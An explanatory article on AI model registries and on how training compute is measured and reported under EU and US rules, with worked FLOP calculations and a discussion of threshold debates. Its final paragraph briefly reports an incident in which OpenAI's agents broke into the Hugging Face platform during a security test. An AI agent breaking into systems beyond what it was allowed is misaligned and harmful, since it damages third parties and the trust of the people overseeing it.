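# Public Model Registries and Training-Compute Reporting as Tools for AI Regulators

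## What a model registry is and what it is for

A model registry is an official database in which the companies or people who train artificial intelligence (AI) models must record information about them. An entry typically names the developer and gives the model's size, the amount of computation used to train it and the results of the developer's own safety tests. Some of this information may be public, while the rest is available only to officials. Registries mostly cover the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

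*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) traces government registration from the tax maps of early states, and the surnames that the Qin state in China imposed from the fourth century BCE, to today's registers of companies, cars, medical devices and share offerings. Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, uses the political scientist James Scott's term "legibility" for what registers give a state, which can tax, inspect or sue only what it can identify. Older AI programs were legible enough because they were part of things regulators already knew, such as a credit-scoring tool in a bank or a tumour detector in a medical device. General-purpose models are harder to regulate this way because any number of businesses can build on them, their developers keep their methods secret, and nobody can yet explain their behaviour from their internal workings.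 Hadfield found that the United States had no registration regime specific to AI as of February 2026.

### Licences, incident reports and company reports

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish registration from licensing. They describe a licence as permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, which an agency typically grants only after a substantial review. Registration, in their account, is closer to a formality. The developer files facts, the agency records them, and only those who fail to file or who file falsely are penalised. They add that the distinction is often unclear in practice, since some schemes called "registration" require an official's approval and so work as licences.

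A registry lists products, such as AI models, while an incident-reporting system records events involving them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps the two separate. Medical device manufacturers list their devices in one database and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to another. Incident reports are much less useful without the list. As Guha and colleagues point out, officials have to work out whether several reports concern the same system, whether that system is still in use and whom to contact about it. They can't answer these questions from a report that a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice unless each model is registered under a unique name.

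Developers also publish reports about their own models, often called "model cards" or "system cards". Where no law applies, the company decides whether to publish a report and what to include, and two companies' reports rarely cover exactly the same points. Under a registry law, developers all answer the same questions and face a penalty for false answers. Guha and colleagues note, though, that proposals differ on whether the public should see the database. Hadfield's proposal would show the details only to government, so an outsider might learn more about a model from a good company report than from the registry.

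### How developers train a model

Much of the information in a registry entry comes from the training process. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long series of additions and multiplications that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a reply. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are the model's parameters. Programmers write a learning procedure instead of setting the parameters by hand, and a computer follows it to change them by trial and error until the network does well at a given task.

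A model's size is its number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, from 2020, ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Some models have many parameters but use only a small fraction of them at a time. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed registry proposal so far, suggests that the number of parameters in use at a time, called active parameters, may be a better guide to what a model can do.

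In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network a very large amount of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and the network learns to predict the next token. GPT-3's training data came to 499 billion tokens. A pre-trained model continues text well but answers questions poorly, so the developer then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of correct answers. The model produces attempts, people or a program score them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. Reinforcement learning from human ratings turned a text-completing model of the GPT-3 type into ChatGPT, which can hold a conversation.

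The stages after pre-training now matter a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that developers were still training larger models but had also made significant gains with "reasoning" systems, which use extra computing power for intermediate steps before they answer. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a German news summary of the review, improvement increasingly comes from post-training, the refinement that follows the initial training run. A registry that recorded only pre-training would miss much of this.

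The arithmetic runs on specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, and a leading developer needs tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication in the number format that the chips use. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly an H100's speed, would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Thirty thousand such chips running at full speed would need less than six weeks. Even specialists confuse the total with the speed. For example, Guha and colleagues spell out the unit as operations per second when they describe thresholds that count total operations.

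### The 2023 proposal and its successors

Registries of algorithms existed before anyone proposed one for large models. New York City set one up in 2019 for the tools its agencies used, and China announced one in 2021 for algorithms that can sway public opinion. Neither was designed to show officials how large a model was or what it could do.

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) objected that policymakers knew only what companies chose to disclose about these models. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where Cuéllar was president, published the proposal in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Hadfield had been an adviser to OpenAI since 2018. They wanted governments to set a threshold slightly above GPT-4's abilities. The developer of any model past it would have to describe the model's size, training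 methods, training data and known abilities, in confidence, to a secure government office. The company would keep the model itself and the data files. It would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model above the threshold or buy its services.

The authors contrasted their plan with the European Union's draft AI Act, which would have put details of such models in a public database and attached other duties to them. They thought existing American laws on export controls and sensitive information might allow a registry to start without new legislation. They also expected law-abiding companies to register, which would let the police focus on those that did not. This benefit assumes officials have some other way of finding unregistered models.

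In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues, with Hadfield as a co-author and Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators, developed the idea into a full design. They kept its confidentiality and its ban on unregistered models, and settled many practical questions, including what developers must file and how to treat successive versions. Developers would register before releasing a model to the public and would pay a share of annual turnover if they broke the rules. The main pressure to comply would come from business customers, who would have to check that their AI model was registered, using a public search page that showed only whether it was. Banks already have to check who their clients are, and employers that a worker may lawfully work. McKernon and colleagues see little point in prosecuting individual chatbot users and expect the rule to have its effect mainly in dealings between businesses.

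In 2026 Hadfield described the threshold more precisely, placing it at the point where government loses visibility. The threshold does not imply that models above it are dangerous. Hadfield also points out that, because customers must check that a model is registered, officials could make every business stop using it by suspending its registration, so the registry also works as an "off-switch". For this to work quickly, a customer's software might have to confirm the registration each time it sends the model a request. Hadfield leaves open whether a company that downloads a freely available model for its own internal work should have to check.

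### Four uses for an entry

McKernon and colleagues describe four purposes for a registry: monitoring the technology, enforcing the law, providing a basis for new rules and building expertise in government. No government yet runs a registry that follows their design, so the cases below are hypothetical.

Monitoring means knowing which models exist, what they can do and how fast they are changing. Suppose a developer reports in its entry that a new model gives real help to someone working with a dangerous pathogen. An official could find every other registered model of similar size and training compute and ask the developers whether they had run the same test. With several years of entries, officials could also use scaling laws to estimate when a worrying ability was likely to appear. These laws are fairly regular relations that researchers have found between a model's abilities and its size,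 data and compute.

A registry entry helps enforcement by linking a model to someone a court can reach. A regulator might receive complaints about products from three unrelated firms. Each firm had to look up its model in the registry before using it, so each can supply the model's identifier. Matching identifiers would show that all three products use the same model, and the entry would give the developer's legal name and address. McKernon and colleagues compare this with company registration, which requires a firm to name an agent who accepts legal papers on its behalf. They have in mind the enforcement of existing laws, such as export controls and the ban on developing biological weapons, as well as new ones.

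Registry entries supply categories that regulators can use in new rules. A ministry might want stricter testing of models whose parameters anyone can download, because a developer cannot withdraw such a model once copies are in circulation. If each entry records whether the parameters are public, the ministry can count the models its rule would cover, see which companies would bear the cost, and use that existing field to define the rule's scope.

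Of a registry's purposes, building expertise in government depends least on the database and most on hiring. Staff who read developers' test results all year would learn to judge them, and a financial supervisor who discovered that most of its banks relied on the same model could ask those staff what the developer's tests had covered. McKernon and colleagues therefore want a government agency to run the registry itself. They cite two cases in which American regulators relied on outsiders. Credit-rating agencies contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis, and investigators traced Boeing's recent failures partly to the company's role in certifying its own aircraft.

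Guha and colleagues argue that registration is most clearly useful when it informs a particular government decision. Enforcement and rule-making easily meet this standard. Monitoring is more doubtful, because an official who finds something alarming in an entry may have no legal power to act on it.

### The drug and chemical registries

Much of the 2024 design follows registries for drugs and chemicals. Firms that make, repackage or relabel drugs for the American market register their premises with the FDA and list their products and activities. The FDA also assigns each medical device a unique identifier in a separate database, so that officials can track it throughout its working life. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires more. A company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance in a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply its identity,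 uses, safety data and toxicology. The agency and the member states evaluate the files, the most worrying substances need special authorisation, and the EU can restrict a substance throughout its territory. Both systems make some information public, such as whether the FDA has approved a drug or how a chemical should be labelled, but keep manufacturing processes confidential.

The comparison is weaker for the contents of an entry. Toxicologists have agreed on tests for whether a chemical is poisonous. McKernon and colleagues accept that no evaluation can yet show that an AI model is safe, so they would ask developers only to report whatever tests they chose to run.

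### Burden, leaks and the road to licensing

Registry paperwork would take time away from companies' research, and the agency would need people to read it. To limit this burden, McKernon and colleagues propose asking almost entirely for facts that a developer already has, with a check for accuracy twice a year. Guha and colleagues worry that a heavy reporting duty could discourage academic and open-source work, which provides much of what outsiders know about large models, and so leave officials knowing less than before. A high threshold removes most of the problem as long as only a handful of laboratories can train models above it, though McKernon and colleagues expect smaller firms to cross it in time.

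A registry also gathers secrets in one place, where a competitor or a hostile state might steal them. The 2024 report cites the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which attackers based in China accessed 22.1 million records. Besides ordinary security standards, the report proposes collecting less information. Developers would not disclose where their data centres are, and they would describe a model's design too loosely for anyone to copy it. This would reduce the damage from a leak, but not by much, because the results of tests for dangerous abilities are among the facts that officials most need and that an attacker could best use.

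The political objection is that registration leads to licensing. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, opposes creating an agency to approve AI products before sale. Its paper *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* treats that idea as part of the same regulatory "onslaught" as compulsory audits and impact statements. To someone who shares that view, a registry looks like a first step towards licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that their proposed registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. It would set no standards for models to meet, and they oppose licensing for now because nobody knows well enough what the standards should be. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, which summarises work by Guha and colleagues, likewise warns that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria, which could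 take years to establish.

This reply does not fully answer the worry. The 2024 report lists licensing, compulsory off-switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development among the things a registry would make possible. The 2023 article calls registration a "foundational step" wherever policymakers want licences. Hadfield's off-switch makes registration still more like licensing. If customers may not use an unregistered model and officials may suspend a registration, the state can take away something the developer holds, which is a large part of what a licence is. Registration can also depend on a safety review, as it does for pesticides, one of Hadfield's own precedents. The US Environmental Protection Agency can refuse to register a pesticide that fails its review. In the 2024 design, a developer who files a complete and truthful entry is registered, and no official judges the model's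 merits. A legislature that wanted to keep it that way could write this into the statute, together with a closed list of grounds for suspension.

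## Measuring training compute, training time and model size

Developers estimate training compute, and they are not required to use a common method. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found no consistent way of measuring and recording compute across the industry, or in some cases between divisions of the same large company. A registry that collects this figure therefore has to include instructions for calculating it.

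The most detailed official rules for measuring training compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them. The hardware method estimates compute from the chips used and how long they ran, and the parameter method estimates it from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed. A developer may use either, or any other method that is accurate enough.

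### Counting from the hardware

The formula for the hardware method is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips achieved on average. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer works out each period separately and adds the results. If the chips were of different types, H is an average weighted by how many there were of each.

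The annex applies this to a language model with one billion parameters, which the Commission calls Model H. Its maker had published a training time of 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so the figure already combines N and L. Multiplying it by 3,600 gives 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The Commission took a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP (989 × 10^12 FLOP) per second and assumed 50% utilisation. The product is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, though the annex gives 6.5 × 10^23.

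Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs to determine. Chips never run at their peak for long, because they wait for data from memory and for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues) recommends assuming 30% when the true figure is unknown, well below the Commission's 50% for Model H.

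Assumptions like these can be far off. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the further training of frontier models, includes one of the few published attempts to apply the EU formula to each stage of training. Utilisation reached 85% in the stage with the longest texts and 56% in a stage of reinforcement learning. The measured figures give a compute total of about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model, roughly 2.2 times the estimate from assuming 30% utilisation throughout.

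The annex also leaves open what "GPU utilisation" means. Common monitoring tools show the share of time in which a chip was doing any work, which can be close to 100% even when the chip performs well under half the arithmetic it could. Erben and colleagues use a stricter measure, the operations the model needed divided by the operations the chips could have performed in the same time. A developer who entered the monitoring tool's percentage would report far too much compute.

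### Counting from the model

The parameter method needs no information about chips. For large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the Commission gives

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations a chip does with each parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the network makes its prediction, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, which works out how to improve the prediction, the chip does two calculations, each about the same size as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on each parameter, and the other passes the error back to the previous layer. Together they add four operations. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark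 for research on scaling laws, also counts two operations forward and four backward.

The annex works this through for Model E, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens:

6 × 1.7 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission does not name the model, but *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the same size, token count and total for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B.

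D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats each time. Training for the annex's Model G made 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so its D is about 10 trillion. If a registry used the dataset size as D, it would understate Model G's compute by a factor of 164.

### Where six is the wrong number

The formula is close for most large language models. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, puts the true multiplier between 5 and 8 and uses 6 as its baseline. One reason it varies is attention, the step in which the network compares each token with others in the same passage. These comparisons take more work per token in longer passages, and the formula leaves that work out. Nvidia's benchmarking guide for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for each training sequence of 8,192 tokens. The formula gives 1.99 ×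 10^16, about 8% less.

The Commission limits the formula to "large" models to try to exclude cases where this matters. A footnote defines these as models whose parameters significantly outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in the input context, the longest passage the model takes in. This excludes almost nothing, since for a context of 131,000 tokens the threshold would be only about 11,000 parameters. The drafters may have meant the width of the model's layers (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token), which runs to thousands, so the comparison would make sense.

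Some networks use the same parameters several times on one token. *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes models that pass each input through the same block of layers repeatedly, so every extra loop adds the computation of the whole block but no parameters. Image networks that slide one small set of parameters across a picture also reuse them. Developers of both kinds of network have to go back to the annex's general rule, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in one full pass.

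The multiplier also changes after pre-training. When a developer freezes part of a model, for instance to add image recognition to a finished text model, each frozen parameter takes four operations per token because the chip no longer calculates how to change it. Reinforcement learning takes about ten operations per parameter for each token of an answer, according to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which counts a forward pass to write the model's answers, another by a fixed reference copy of the model, and the ordinary training step. A developer who applied the usual six would miss around two fifths of the work.

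It is easy to miscount training compute by accident. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that an automatic counting tool left out the attention calculations, so the counts for the affected runs had to be recomputed. Counting tools also differ on whether a multiplication followed by an addition is one operation or two, which alone can halve a reported figure. The Commission's formula requires counting it as two, although the annex never says so explicitly.

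### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts", so it has far fewer active parameters than total parameters. P has to be the active count because the chip does no arithmetic with the inactive parameters. Both *ÜberWeb* and Erben and colleagues use the active count. The annex defines P as the total number of parameters, but only for dense models, where the two counts are equal.

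Counting active or total parameters can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's 10^25 threshold for models with systemic risk. With total parameters, it gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, fifteen times as much and above the threshold.

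If a registry form asked only for "number of parameters", an official could not tell whether the answer was the model's total or only the parameters used to process each token, and so would not know which calculation to make. Both counts are worth having, since the total determines how much memory is needed to hold the model, and so who could run a copy. McKernon and colleagues' proposal lists size in parameters separately from the compute used in training, retraining and post-training.

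Another form of sparsity sets half the parameters to zero in a fixed pattern, so that suitable chips can skip them. Erben and colleagues would count only operations on the non-zero parameters and adjust the chip's peak speed in the hardware formula to match.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Fewer bits make each number less exact but let the chip work faster. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989 teraFLOP per second in a 16-bit format and 1,979 in an 8-bit one.

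The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading AI developers, recommends the same in *Measuring Training Compute*, arguing that the number of operations is the main driver of a model's abilities. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic does only slightly better than one trained in 16-bit arithmetic with the same number of operations.

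Under this rule, a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can perform about twice as many countable operations in the same number of chip-hours, so reported compute rises. H must also be the peak speed for the format actually used. If a developer trained in 16-bit arithmetic but used the 8-bit speed from the data sheet, the hardware estimate would double. Where a run mixes formats on the same chips and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, which tends to overestimate compute.

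Erben and colleagues are less convincing on more extreme cases. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to about 0.16 for experimental networks that replace most multiplications with one-bit operations. They derive that number from the energy the operations consume, which is hard to reconcile with counting all operations equally regardless of precision, since energy should then not affect the count.

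### Checking compute, time and size against one another

The two methods share no inputs, so an official who has the figures for both can check whether they agree. If a developer reports a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the parameter method gives 6 × 400 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer also reports 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 teraFLOP per second, and 40% utilisation, the cluster performs about 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second and would need about 66 days to do that much computation. A reported training time close to that would be consistent with the parameter estimate.

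At 30% utilisation, the same chips running for the same 66 days would perform only 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter less than the model's size and data require, so either the utilisation or one of the other figures is wrong. An official can also calculate utilisation from the other figures. If the developer claimed to have trained the model in 66 days with 8,000 chips, utilisation would have to be 80%, far above the usual range, which would justify asking the developer about the claim.

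Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to repeat the calculations for a real model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens, up to 16,384 H100 chips and utilisation of 38% to 43%. The parameter method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta uses. The hardware method gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more, based on the 30.84 million chip-hours in Meta's model card, 989 teraFLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation.

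Interruptions to training and the omission of attention plausibly explain most of the gap. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during one 54-day stretch of pre-training and estimated that the cluster did useful work a little over 90% of the time. If the chip-hours include the stoppages, the hardware figure falls to about 4.0 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues' detailed count, which includes attention, is 4.06 × 10^25. With both corrections, the two methods agree to within a few per cent.

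Training time is ambiguous in the same way. 30.84 million chip-hours spread over 16,384 chips is about 78 days, while the arithmetic alone would take about 68 days at 40% utilisation. A registry that asks for "training time" needs to specify whether it means chip-hours or calendar days, and whether to leave out interruptions.

Outsiders can also misread published figures. Meta's cluster had 24,000 chips but the run used at most about 16,000 of them, so an estimate based on the cluster's size would be about 50% too high. The total at the top of the model card's table, 39.3 million chip-hours, covers three different models.

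The two estimates rarely match this closely. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models with enough published data and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The annex to their study gives the harmonic mean instead, which would be slightly lower. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation, and developers may use just one method. An official who wants to compare the two has to ask for the inputs.

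The two methods can agree even when the reported figures are false. If the invented developer reported 11.25 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and 30% utilisation instead of 40%, both methods would give 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. *FLOP around and find out* points out that thresholds in the EU and California depend entirely on developers' own reports. Catching consistent misreporting requires evidence from outside the company, such as a cloud provider's records.

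### What counts as training

Developers also need to know which calculations to include, since they use chips for much more than the main training run. The Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters when it decides whether a model is a general-purpose model, which depends partly on a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer must report cumulative compute, which covers everything that contributed to the model's capabilities before release and includes later fine-tuning.

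The broad count includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data (training material produced by a model), even for samples the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. Developers need not count the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. On that wording, a developer could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

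The EU count excludes several large items, including evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), failed experiments, and calculations repeated only to save memory. The Commission also leaves out the training of "teacher" models, whose outputs a smaller "student" model learns to imitate, and of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

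California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a simpler rule that counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Its definition does not mention synthetic data or teacher models. Other US state laws likewise count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. President Biden's order, since withdrawn, also added pre-training to post-training and left out synthetic data, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff. China's filing rules for algorithms and chatbots do not depend on training compute, so they contain no counting rule.

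The table applies the EU and California rules to an invented developer who trains a student model with the help of a larger teacher.

| Activity | FLOP | EU cumulative count | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.5 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | 1.5 × 10^24 | counted | not mentioned |
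| Training the teacher | 4.0 × 10^25 | left out | not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 × 10^24 | left out | not mentioned |
| Evaluations | 1.0 × 10^23 | left out | not mentioned |
| Total counted | | 1.05 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^24 |

The developer spent about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP in all and would report a fifth of it in the EU. Synthetic data alone takes the model over the EU threshold. (In California it would be far below the line either way, because the threshold there is 10^26.)

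Generating synthetic data can take a substantial share of the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI estimates that generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, though it calls phi-4 an extreme case. Erben and colleagues wanted to exclude reusable synthetic data from the count, arguing that a company that buys such data and one that generates it end up with equally capable models and should not report different totals. They acknowledged that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to count, and the Commission followed the recitals.

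The most consequential exclusion is the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. A company that keeps its teacher in-house and sells only the student could therefore report a modest total for a very capable model. However, compute used to run the teacher to produce private training data still counts.

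The reasons for excluding a teacher model's training compute are practical. Several students may learn from one teacher, and Erben and colleagues saw no reliable way to work out how much a teacher's training compute contributes to any one student's abilities. Counting all of it for each student would give small models enormous totals. Epoch AI accepts that nobody yet understands how these sources of compute combine, but warns that the counted compute may account for a shrinking share of what makes models capable.

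Combined models raise a similar problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who builds a model from existing ones includes the compute used to train them. Erben and colleagues discuss ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that are joined into one mixture-of-experts model, which would count as 10^26 FLOP under the guidelines. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, or 10^25 FLOP, because they argue that joining models does not multiply their abilities. They concede that a developer could use this method to hide compute.

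### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, partly because developers often have to make the estimate before training finishes. If a developer reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the actual figure may therefore be anywhere from 0.63 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^25, a range that includes the 10^25 threshold. With this margin, a model is clearly on one side of the threshold only if the reported figure is below about 0.77 × 10^25 or above about 1.43 × 10^25.

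Developers must report training compute to two significant digits when they notify the Commission, as in 2.3 × 10^25. With a 30% margin, the actual value could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25, so the second digit means little.

The margin covers most disagreements between the two methods. If one estimate is up to about 1.86 times the other, the true value can still lie within 30% of both. Erben and colleagues' average gap of 1.4 is well below that limit, but their results varied enough that some models probably exceeded it. An assumed utilisation can also use up the whole margin, as the 2.2-fold difference in *Thomson* shows. That model was far too small for the error to matter, but a developer near 10^25 could not responsibly rely on a default utilisation of 30%.

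The Frontier Model Forum's tolerance is much tighter because it covers only shortcuts that a developer knowingly takes. Developers may, for example, ignore the small calculations that stabilise each layer, as long as all their shortcuts together change the total by less than 5%. The Commission's 30% tolerance also has to cover gaps in the developer's knowledge.

A developer whose estimate is below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, so the Commission would not normally learn of an estimate of 0.9 × 10^25 unless it asked. The guidelines still require the developer to record its method, assumptions and uncertainties, and to keep tracking compute throughout the model's life. If pre-training used 0.9 × 10^25 and reinforcement learning then used another 20% of that amount, the total would reach 1.08 × 10^25 and the developer would have to notify.

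## Training-compute thresholds as the test for who must report

A developer first needs to estimate its training compute to find out whether it has to report anything. The EU and several American states chose training compute as the test largely because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. They could instead have used the model's capabilities, its number of users or its developer's revenue.

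Heim and Koessler (2024) make the case for this test in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and measure it at little cost. If the developer rents chips, the cloud provider can confirm the amount used without revealing how the model works. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold exempts small firms without regulators having to define them. Using less compute to stay below the threshold usually makes a model worse, so developers have less to gain from evading it.

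Training compute is only indirectly linked to danger. Scaling laws relate compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, which makes misuse more harmful and also leads more people to rely on the model, so a failure does more damage. Each of these relationships is weaker than the one before it. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude guide to ability and a cruder one to the risk of large-scale harm.

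### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it decides | H100 chip-hours needed | Rental cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 | Whether a model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose | 70,000 | $140,000 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Whether the law presumes systemic risk | 7 million | $14 million |
| President Biden's 2023 order (withdrawn) | 10^26 | Whether the developer had to report to the federal government | 70 million | $140 million |
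| California's SB 53 and similar state laws | 10^26 | Whether a model is a "frontier model" | 70 million | $140 million |

The last two columns assume 40% utilisation and rent of $2 per chip-hour, and they cover only the counted compute. Biden's order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

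None of these numbers marks a point at which models become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make this criticism of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill used 10^26 FLOP, though no research had found that models trained with that much compute were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of its supporters described the number as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4. Critics replied that ordinary models would exceed the threshold as compute got cheaper, so legislators added a second condition, that the compute had cost at least $100 million. The choice of number greatly affects which models are covered. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is well above the European threshold and well below the American one.

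### A filter for closer inspection

Heim and Koessler would use a training-compute threshold as an initial filter, not to decide which safety measures a developer must take. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine what else it has to do. Regulators could impose some precautions straight away, as long as they could lift any that the tests showed to be unnecessary. Heim and Koessler think most rules about AI should not depend on training compute at all.

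Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises Hooker as claiming that the relationship between compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, meaning that more compute does not reliably bring more risk. Training compute also leaves out abilities that come from how people use a model after training. Heim and Koessler take seriously Hooker's warning that thresholds may soon be out of date, but think Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for.

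The two sides agree that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they differ over how much that matters in a filter. That depends on which mistakes the filter makes. If the threshold covers a harmless model, testing can show that the model is harmless, and the developer has lost some time. But people outside the company may never examine a dangerous model that is below the threshold. The filter argument therefore answers complaints about needless coverage well, but it is a weak response to Hooker's main concern, which was omissions.

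A model registry can use a low threshold because unnecessary entries do little harm. Filing facts that the developer already has takes far less work than running a safety programme. A legislature could require registration at 10^25 FLOP and reserve heavier duties for models that do worrying things in tests.

### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before. An agency that could read every entry in 2025 might need several times as many staff to do so in 2028.

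These numbers depend on outsiders' estimates, because most leading developers keep their compute secret. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art, and that some used far less. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, reported McCandlish's view that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, had estimated the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but after the disclosure thought that several of them were probably below 10^26.

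A registry that used the American threshold would therefore omit most of a leading developer's models from that year. McCandlish added that the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform during a security test. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. It expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

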